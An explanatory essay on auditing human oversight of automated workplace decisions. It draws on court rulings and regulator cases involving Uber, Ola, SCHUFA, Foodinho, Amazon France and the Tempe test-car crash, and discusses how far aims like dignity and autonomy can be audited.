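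People subject to a system can also answer questions that its overseers can't. In March 2026, French public research institutes and the medical charity Médecins du Monde published a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux. According to Human Rights Watch, it found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. These findings concern pay and hours, not oversight, but they suggest why a courier might not contest a suspension even if the platform offers a review. In a survey of their own, auditors could ask suspended couriers whether they knew that software had made the decision, whether anyone gave them reasons, and whether a person replied to their complaint.

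Low response rates can make a questionnaire's results nearly worthless. Suppose the warehouse firm sends a questionnaire to 600 employees and 150 reply, of whom 90 (60%) say that nobody told them about the software. The true share among all 600 could be anything from 15%, if everyone who didn't reply had been told, to 90%, if none of them had. The auditor could narrow this range by visiting a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

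### What Uber could prove about its reviewers

In court, an employer has to defend its description of its own oversight against someone with a reason to dispute it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud.

Uber argued that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software first flagged possible fraud by applying dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information. This kind of evidence had been enough at first instance in 2021. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed.

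The appeal court wanted proof that human review had affected Uber's decisions. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the company gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and made its decision based on the conversation. Uber also had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which otherwise relies largely on the drivers' side. The court also saw no evidence that three of the drivers had been able to give their point of view. It concluded that Uber had not shown the manual checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", and that the decisions on these three drivers were based solely on automated processing.

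The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is fairly weak evidence of real intervention, since a manager can hold one after already making a decision. An auditor should also ask how many interviews changed the outcome.

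The warehouse firm could prepare for such a dispute by keeping records of its reviewers' training and work history, a count of the recommendations they rejected after speaking to the employee, and a few dated cases that show what persuaded them. It would start with its written procedure. The district court had accepted a description of Uber's procedure, but the appeal court asked what results the procedure had produced.

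Uber told TechCrunch that the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers whose accounts it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The second point is fair, because the court decided that Uber had not proved its case for three people, not that the team never did its job. Court cases are also a selected sample, because a driver has no reason to sue if a careful reviewer saved their account.

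### Ola and the right to an explanation

Three drivers brought the related case against Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company. They wanted information about its fraud probability scores, its earnings profiles of drivers, and how it allocated journeys. Ola had handed over some digital files and documents, but the court found them insufficient. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

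Uber and Ola both argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets. The court rejected this as a reason to withhold everything, since the companies could have released part of the information. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, reports that the companies had to disclose which factors they considered and how much weight each one had at an aggregate level. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the case record kept by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions.

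The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the algorithm applies only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under this reading, a driver who suspects that the human review was a sham needs information about the algorithm to prove it, but is entitled to that information only if the review was a sham. The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost on both the automated decision and the request for information.

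In 2020, Austria's data protection authority granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The AI Act was still a proposal when Metikoš wrote. Article 86, added since then, gives a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, whether or not a person made the final choice.

### The Dutch fine against Uber in 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case, the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently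 blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

Uber disputes part of the Dutch regulator's findings and plans to appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The regulator says that computers made some of the permanent decisions. An auditor should treat whether they did as an open question until a court has examined the evidence.

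The part about temporary blocks is more useful to other employers. A company may review an account carefully before closing it for good but suspend one without any review, although the driver stops earning in both cases. An auditor should therefore list every harmful effect a system can have, including temporary ones, and identify the person who acts before each one. If the warehouse software took employees off the roster while their cases waited for review, the manager's approval would come too late to protect their pay.

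The case also shows that this kind of evidence arrives slowly. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, so the decision describes software and staffing that Uber may have replaced years ago.

Regulators and courts have more trouble with decisions that are too small and frequent for anyone to review one by one. The Amsterdam court noted in 2023 that Uber's pricing applies to every passenger a driver carries, and that these successive decisions together determine the driver's income. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation WIE International's summary of a summons in a Dutch class action, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention. No court has ruled on the claim. The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. In a provisional report, Oxera found that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data were earning less per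 hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The data came from drivers who had requested access to their records, and drivers who suspect a loss are probably more likely to do so.

### Scores that other people follow

Sometimes the company that produces a score and the company that acts on it can each say the other is responsible. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes a case in which a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit agency, calculated her score. When she asked SCHUFA in 2018 how it had reached the score, it gave her only basic information because it regarded the details as a commercial secret.

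In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA produces a credit score, that is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection. SCHUFA could deny having made any decision, while the bank could point to its loan officer and would not know how the score had been calculated.

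The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that rates job applicants for hundreds of employers. But the ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score is as ambiguous as a low override rate. An auditor can learn more from cases in which the score and the file conflict. If a recruiter rejects nine out of ten applicants who have an excellent file but a poor score, she is drawing strongly on the score.

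In February 2025 the court ruled on another credit score, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person is entitled to an explanation she can understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. An auditor can test an employer's standard explanation by giving it to a few employees and asking them which of their records led to the result.

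The Italian data protection authority has twice examined the system that Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy, used to rank its couriers. The system gave each courier an "excellence" score that decided who could book the best shifts first. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision that excluded them from work. In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million. It had opened the second investigation after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and the system sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms and conditions. Couriers who lost their accounts received the same standard message, without being told how to contest the decision. An auditor who finds an old order against a company should therefore check whether the company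 fixed the problem, even if it paid the fine.

Italian courts have been stricter with public employers. In 2016 the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and at least 10,000 received the wrong posting, according to a newspaper report that Biber cites. The administrative court of Lazio held in 2019 that software may play only an "auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions. An auditor applying this principle still has to work out what an official must do for the software's role to remain auxiliary.

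### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo driven by an automated system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to supervise the system, sat behind the wheel and could have braked at any time. She was the main safeguard, because Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving.

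The National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the 2018 Uber test car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It warned the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to react. Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

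The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the drop in attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

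*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators of highly automated systems take the moral and legal blame when these systems, which they barely control, fail. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. She develops the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447.

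The criminal cases in Arizona fit her argument well. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The NTSB's findings fit the crumple zone account less well. Vasquez had more than minimal control, since she had a brake pedal, a view of the road and probably enough time to react. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power. Her self-control is harder to judge, because long, uneventful drives make anyone's mind wander. Watching a phone is different from letting one's mind wander, but Uber had removed the colleague who might have objected to the phone and seldom used the camera that would have shown it. The investigators held both Vasquez and Uber responsible, so an operator need not become a crumple zone if someone with access to the company's records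 examines her working conditions as well as her conduct.

Hindsight also biases accident reports. Investigators know which moment mattered, but Vasquez had no sign that it would differ from thousands of uneventful ones. Similarly, an auditor who opens the file of an employee she knows was wrongly dismissed goes straight to the leave record. She can reduce this bias by mixing the file with ordinary ones and giving them to other reviewers who don't know the outcome. If they miss the error too, the problem probably lies in the job rather than the person who handled the case.

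### What worker representatives and inspectors can demand

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, can sometimes obtain evidence that an outside auditor can't. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This covers logs of how fast reviewers work, as well as software that reads timecards. When a council has to assess an AI system, the law presumes that it needs an expert, so the employer, who pays for the expert, can't dispute the need.

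A German employer must also consult the works council before every dismissal and give its reasons, and a dismissal without that consultation is void. For the employee on protected leave, the consultation would be another chance to catch the mistake, and council members may know her personally. The council can object to the dismissal but can't veto it, and it can do little to help if the employer gives "chronic absence" as the only explanation. An auditor can compare the reasons the council received with the software's output.

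The EU Platform Work Directive gives representatives of app-based workers comparable rights. According to Legal 500, these include written information about automated systems before a platform introduces or changes them, a copy of the data protection impact assessment, and help from an expert of their choice. The platform must pay the expert's reasonable costs if it has more than 250 workers in the country. It must also provide private channels through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and it may not monitor those channels. Couriers who never meet at a workplace may have no other way to discover that others received the same unexplained suspension.

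Collective agreements can add to workers' rights. The 2021 agreement for Spain's banking sector gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. Employees who disagree with a decision based only on algorithms can request intervention by a person the bank has designated. Banks must also inform workers' representatives when they base personnel decisions exclusively on digital models without human intervention. This information must cover at least the data, the logic and the evaluation of the results.

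Representatives could use that list almost unchanged as a request for documents. But the word "exclusively" weakens the clause. A bank whose managers approve every recommendation without reviewing it can claim that it has nothing to report, and the union then lacks the information to show that no real review took place. A union negotiating a similar clause should extend it to decisions that software supports, as the Platform Work Directive does for explanations.

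Labour inspectors have stronger powers of entry. The International Labour Organization's Convention No. 81, in force since 1950, requires ratifying countries to let inspectors enter a workplace without notice at any hour, examine records, and question staff alone. It also requires inspectors to keep the source of any complaint confidential. An inspector who arrived at the warehouse at ten in the evening could see who reviews recommendations on the night shift and ask that person, without a manager present, what happened after the last refusal.

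Labour inspectors can only enforce rules within their remit, and in many countries labour law does not yet specify what a reviewer of software must do. Data protection authorities in the EU can also enter premises and demand access to personal data, but they look for breaches of data protection law rather than excessive caseloads. In California, SB 947 will give the Labor Commissioner a specific rule to enforce.

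## Human-centred aims that resist auditing

California's Labor Commissioner will be able to check whether a person corroborated a dismissal, because SB 947 describes that step. The warehouse firm's handbook promises that "technology serves our people", but that promise does not describe a step an inspector could check.

The EU AI Act contains a similar promise in one of its recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties. Citing an expert group's guidelines, the recital describes AI under human oversight as something humans can control and as "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy". Auditors have ways to test that control, but service, dignity and autonomy are the reasons for wanting it. Before agreeing to audit any of these aims, an auditor should ask what would count as failing it and whether a second competent auditor would reach the same conclusion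 from the same evidence.

### Serving people

Suppose the warehouse firm installs software that decides which items each picker collects and in what order. Parcels reach customers a day sooner, the firm saves €400,000 a year, and pay rises by 30 cents an hour. But back injuries rise from four to six a year per 100 workers. One auditor concludes that the software serves people, because thousands of customers and every worker gain something. Another gives more weight to the injuries and concludes the opposite. Both auditors have the correct figures, but "people" can mean workers, customers or the firm's owners, and their interests conflict. Another recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 6*, makes human well-being the ultimate aim of AI but leaves open whose well-being comes first.

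In December 2023, the French regulator CNIL fined Amazon's warehouse company in France €32 million in a case mainly about the hand-held scanners that record each employee's tasks. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024), defended such systems as necessary for safety, quality and efficiency, and for tracking parcels in line with customers' expectations. In its own statement, Amazon gave the example of a customer in Metz who places an order at a busy moment, when the system lets the warehouse move staff from storing products to packing them.

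In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL accepts that business needs could justify using scanners, but concludes that the monitoring put employees under continuous pressure and contributed directly to Amazon's economic gains. CNIL's finding about the pressure and Amazon's claim about the customer in Metz could both be correct.

An auditor could read the warehouse firm's promise as covering only employees, which is probably what "our people" means. She would still have to compare their situation with what would have happened without the software, which nobody can observe. For example, injuries may have risen because the firm started to sell heavier goods.

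The firm could learn something from an experiment that installs the software in only three of its six warehouses, chosen at random. With so few sites, the evidence would be weak. There are 20 ways to choose three warehouses from six, so even if the three with the software had the three highest injury rates, that would happen by chance one time in 20. A retailer with 60 warehouses could learn much more, but it still couldn't tell whether a particular picker would have hurt her back without the software.

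Two auditors would surely agree that a system had failed if it left workers, customers and owners all worse off. An employer would have little reason to keep such a system.

### Respecting dignity

Auditors would probably agree that a firm failed to respect its workers' dignity if it announced each worker's toilet breaks over a loudspeaker. Ordinary cases are harder to judge. Suppose an employee misses 12 shifts without a reason, the software counts them correctly, and a reviewer reads the whole file before approving her dismissal, which she learns of from a message on her phone. Auditors might disagree about whether the firm respected her dignity.

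*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), a proposal for a new social contract on data, ties dignity to genuine human oversight, with people keeping the final say or review in areas such as employment. The firm passes that test. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) starts from Kant's rule against treating people merely as means and adds the philosopher Emmanuel Mounier's idea that people realise their dignity through free engagement with others. An auditor who held that view might fail the firm because nobody spoke to the worker.

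*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten central capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires, including bodily health. On this view, the auditor would need to know how losing the job affected the employee, for instance whether she could still afford medical care.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) explained why some disagreements of this kind may never end. He imagined a championship without points or judges, in a game similar to skittles. One team relies on speed, others on direction or spin, and each team's supporters call it the champion because they believe it plays the game best. Another match can't settle the question, because the supporters disagree about what playing well means.

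On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to credit something with value. That thing has several parts, which people can rank differently, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. They know that others use the concept differently, and they defend their own use against the rest. Their arguments can be respectable even though none will resolve the dispute.

Gallie argued that the teams compete for the same title if each developed its style from an example they all accept, such as a famous earlier team. He was answering the objection that they may be playing different games and sharing only a word, in which case separating the meanings would end the quarrel. His cases included art, democracy and the Christian tradition. Dignity may have a comparable shared source in agreed examples of its violation, such as slavery, but that is less certain.

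When two parties disagree about "dignity", an auditor should first check whether they mean different things by the word. If the personnel department means privacy and the union means courtesy, two separate criteria may satisfy both. If both value privacy and courtesy but disagree about which should take priority, an auditor who defines "dignity" is taking a side.

The Amazon case shows that competent reviewers can differ widely even on a narrower question. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that three indicators CNIL had judged illegal were lawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains the court's reasoning.

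| Indicator | CNIL's view | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun": an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Monitors every storage action to the nearest second | Detects handling errors and does not impose a working speed |
| "Idle time": a scanner inactive for about ten minutes or more | Employees may have to justify any interruption | Proportionate, because shorter pauses do not trigger it |
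| "Latency" | Records interruptions of one to ten minutes | Covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

Part of the disagreement about latency seems to be factual, and an auditor could settle it by checking what the software records. The rest is about how much monitoring is too much. On the more precise question of retention, CNIL and the court agreed that Amazon had not justified keeping all the indicators for 31 days.

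Under data protection law, both bodies weighed the intrusion against the company's purposes. Neither ruled on dignity itself, which may not allow that kind of weighing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls dignity a "debate stopper" because someone who invokes it denies that usefulness can justify the treatment at all. A ruling that the idle-time indicator is proportionate therefore does not address the complaint of a picker who finds it degrading.

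### Supporting workers' autonomy

Autonomy looks easier to audit because much of it consists of choices that an auditor can list. Before the firm introduced the picking software, pickers chose their route, the order of their tasks and their pace. Now they choose only their pace. Two auditors who watched the work would probably agree on that, and if the firm had promised to preserve all three choices, they would agree that it had broken its promise.

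A promise to "support autonomy" is not very specific, and a longer list of choices does not always mean more freedom. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* gives the extreme example that gaining the capability to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing. A picker who can choose among 12 screen colours but can't decide when to drink water has gained very little.

Auditors may agree on what autonomy means and still have no correct outcome to judge a decision against. Suppose the firm's scheduling software has to fill four night shifts that nobody wants. It could let people choose in order of seniority, draw lots, or exempt the parents of small children. Each rule gives some employees more control over their lives and others less. If a manager overrides the rota, no record can show that her version is right, in the way that a leave record can show whether a dismissal was right. The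 manager's autonomy may also conflict with that of her staff, who might prefer a rigid rule to her discretion.

### Reliable measures of the wrong thing

Faced with these difficulties, a firm may try to measure autonomy with a number. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains what can go wrong. Autonomy is a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, so a firm has to make assumptions to infer it from things it can observe. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated on an unchanged construct, and valid if those results capture the construct.

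Jacobs and Wallach describe American healthcare software that selected patients for extra help with complex conditions. The aim was to find those with the greatest care needs, but many models used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Costs are easy to record consistently, but Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one model, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected. Measuring costs more carefully would not have helped, because cost was the wrong measure of need.

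The difference can be written as

recorded score = true level + systematic error + random error

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. If employees answer a survey carelessly, their mistakes tend to cancel out as more people reply. If everyone adds half a point because they think their manager will read the answers, surveying 600 employees gives a more precise average that is still half a point too high. The error may also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstated their height but men did so more.

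Suppose the warehouse firm measures autonomy by counting the choices the picking software offers in a shift. The log records about 40 every day, so the measure is reliable. But if a picker who declines a route always gets a longer one next, most of those choices give the picker little autonomy. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and an auditor could check the firm's count against each.

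| Aspect | Question about the count of choices |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible to people who know the work? |
| Content validity | Does the count cover pace, breaks and methods, or only routes? |
| Convergent validity | Do pickers with more choices also score higher on an established measure of autonomy? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the count mostly reflect something else, such as how busy the warehouse is? |
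| Predictive validity | Does the count predict related facts, such as how often pickers change their own working methods? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does the count fit what researchers already expect, for example that close supervision reduces autonomy? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to pickers once the firm starts to use the count? |

The answers are a matter of degree, so an auditor can't treat the seven questions as yes or no. Agreement between two measures doesn't validate either one if both have the same flaw. For example, two counts of on-screen choices would match closely, but both would miss the longer routes.

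Combining several measures into one score can hide a value judgement. Suppose one warehouse scores 80 out of 100 for control over shifts and 40 for control over working methods, while another scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the first warehouse scores higher overall, by 60 to 57.5. If working methods count twice as much as shifts, the second scores higher, by 60 to about 53. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of value, because expressing them in mathematics makes them less accessible to the people they affect. They think it is enough to state which meaning of a contested construct a measure uses, even if not everyone agrees on that meaning.

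A proxy may also lose its meaning once it becomes a target, an effect often called Goodhart's law. If warehouse managers earn a bonus when the software offers pickers at least 60 choices a shift, they can ask the vendor to add 20 trivial choices to the existing 40 without giving pickers any more freedom. Override quotas have the same weakness. Jacobs and Wallach describe how, after districts used test results to judge teachers, schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test.

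### Audits that produce comfort

A firm could still get an auditor to certify that it respects human dignity. The auditor might confirm that the firm has a dignity policy, an officer responsible for it and a course that 98% of managers have completed. The certificate would reassure customers and directors, although nobody had asked dismissed employees how the firm had treated them.

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, attributes the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that these demands are a poor match for what audits can do. Auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of the work itself, so their reports can reassure people without informing them much. Checklists in general carry this risk, but it is greater for dignity because nobody has agreed what would count as failing.

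Power also argues that audits impose their own values and can harm the organisations they examine. A supervisor who used to spend half an hour talking with an upset employee might now spend ten of those minutes filling in a "dignity interaction" form, which would improve the audit trail but shorten the conversation.

Auditing can still be useful. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) concludes that accounting and auditing are not inherently harmful to an organisation's values and may even enhance them. For example, a manager who must write down her reasons for a dismissal may notice that she has none. To judge whether a certificate offers evidence or only reassurance, a reader can ask what finding would have made the auditor refuse it, and whether the auditor looked where such a finding could appear.

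### What questionnaires can measure

Occupational psychologists have measured parts of these aims for decades, which is a fair objection to pessimism about auditing them. The Work Design Questionnaire, which Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey published in 2006, measures workers' freedom over scheduling, decisions and working methods separately. The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire covers influence at work, along with demands, stress and other conditions. Researchers have tested both far more thoroughly than a firm could test its own questions.

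If 200 pickers rate their freedom to choose their methods at 3.6 out of 5 before the software arrives and 2.7 afterwards, the firm has important evidence that they have lost autonomy. Two auditors would agree on the drop but might disagree about whether 2.7 is acceptable, or whether higher pay makes up for the loss.

Scores can also improve while the job stays the same. Suppose 50 of 100 pickers rate their freedom at 2 and the other 50 rate it at 4, for an average of 3. Thirty of the dissatisfied pickers leave, and their replacements, who never knew the old job, rate their freedom at 4. The average rises to 3.6. People who stay may also lower their expectations. In the 1970s, the psychologist Agnes Bruggemann described one form of this as "resigned job satisfaction", in which workers feel content because they have stopped hoping for anything better.

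An auditor can reduce the problem by following the same people over time, interviewing those who leave, and asking what workers can do as well as how they feel. Lowered expectations are less likely to affect the answer to "Can you stop for two minutes without explaining why?" than the answer to "Are you satisfied with your freedom?" Nussbaum's approach has the same advantage because it focuses on what people are able to do, although someone must still decide which abilities matter.

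Replacing the questionnaire with cameras that detect strain would create new disputes. Langer and colleagues point out that the AI Act prohibits some systems that infer emotions but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue. They ask which category fatigue belongs to when it is a symptom of depression.

### Checking the design process

An auditor can check how a vendor designed its product instead of measuring results. ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, requires designers to study the people who will use a system and the conditions they work in, specify what those users need, produce designs, and evaluate the designs against those needs, repeating steps as necessary. An auditor can ask for dated observation notes, test results and a list of the changes that followed. If no test ever led to a change, the vendor may have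 documented the process without following it.

A vendor can also follow the human-centred process in ISO 9241-210 conscientiously and produce a harmful system. The main users of dismissal software are the reviewers. If they ask for fewer clicks, the vendor might design a screen that lets them approve a dismissal without opening the leave record, and they might love it. The standard also covers other stakeholders, so the designers should consider the employees whom the software evaluates, but they may put the paying customer's needs first. A finding that the vendor followed the standard therefore supports the claim that its process was human-centred, but not that the software serves the employees it evaluates.

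### Letting the affected people decide

Consultation deals better with contested meanings, because the people affected help decide what "serving" them requires. The EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees applies to larger workplaces and covers decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Employee representatives must receive information early enough to study it, be able to meet the employer, and get a reasoned response to their opinion. An auditor can check each of these steps against dated documents.

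The auditor should also look for signs that consultation could have changed the outcome. If the firm signed the software contract in March and first met the works council in May, the council was discussing a decision the firm had already made. But even timely consultation doesn't give employees a veto under the directive, so the firm can listen carefully, reply in detail and still install the software unchanged.

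An agreement is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on who was represented in the negotiations. A works council might accept idle-time monitoring in return for a raise of €1 an hour for permanent staff, while temporary workers are monitored without getting the raise. Temporary workers are easily overlooked. CNIL found that until April 2020 Amazon's French warehouse company had not properly informed its temporary workers about the data it collected. Customers are usually not represented at all. Representatives may also agree to terms they consider bad because they fear that the site will close.

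Consultation can therefore give a firm a legitimate interpretation of its promise for the time being. Because circumstances and opinions change, the agreement should set a date for reopening the question.

### How to sort commitments

Before accepting an assignment, an auditor can divide a broad promise into its parts and put each part through this test:

1. Could the firm name in advance a fact that would prove failure, and do independent auditors agree when they look for it? If so, audit the commitment directly.
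2. If not, does a procedure exist through which the law or the affected people settle what the commitment requires, and can it produce a result that the employer dislikes? If so, audit the procedure and certify only that.
3. If neither applies, the firm should defend the commitment in open argument, and nobody should certify it.

The auditor can test agreement by giving two colleagues the same 100 cases and keeping them apart. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches that occur by chance:

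κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two colleagues agree on 82 of 100 cases. If each judged half of the cases to be failures, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.64, which is fairly good. If each found only ten failures, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be zero. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the criterion is valid, because two people who learned from the same manual can make the same mistake.

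Some promises that the warehouse firm might make would come out as follows.

| Commitment | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No dismissal takes effect before a reviewer approves it | Audit directly | One contrary payroll entry proves failure |
| Pickers can choose the order of their tasks | Audit directly | Auditors can watch the work and try to change the order |
| We design our software around its users | Audit the procedure | ISO 9241-210 sets out steps that leave evidence |
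| Workers have a say in what the software monitors | Audit the procedure | Dated information, meetings and replies show whether they did |
| Technology serves our people | Argue openly | Interests conflict, and the comparison is unobservable |
| We respect human dignity | Argue openly | Competent auditors can apply different conceptions |

A firm and its works council can make part of a commitment auditable by agreeing on a specific practice it requires. If they agree that dignity requires a conversation before every dismissal, an auditor can check whether those conversations took place. The certificate should then state that a manager spoke to each employee before dismissing them, not that the firm respects dignity, because a manager could hold every conversation on time and be cruel in all of them.

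Employers might welcome auditors' refusal to certify dignity for the wrong reason, because they could then promise it without being checked. But an auditor who can't certify that a workplace respects dignity can still report a clear violation. If she hears toilet breaks announced over a loudspeaker, she should put that in her report.

The firm could publish each year how it interprets the promises left to open debate, with separate figures for workers, customers and owners. Workers' representatives could write a reply, which the firm would print uncut. An auditor could check the figures and confirm that the whole reply appeared.
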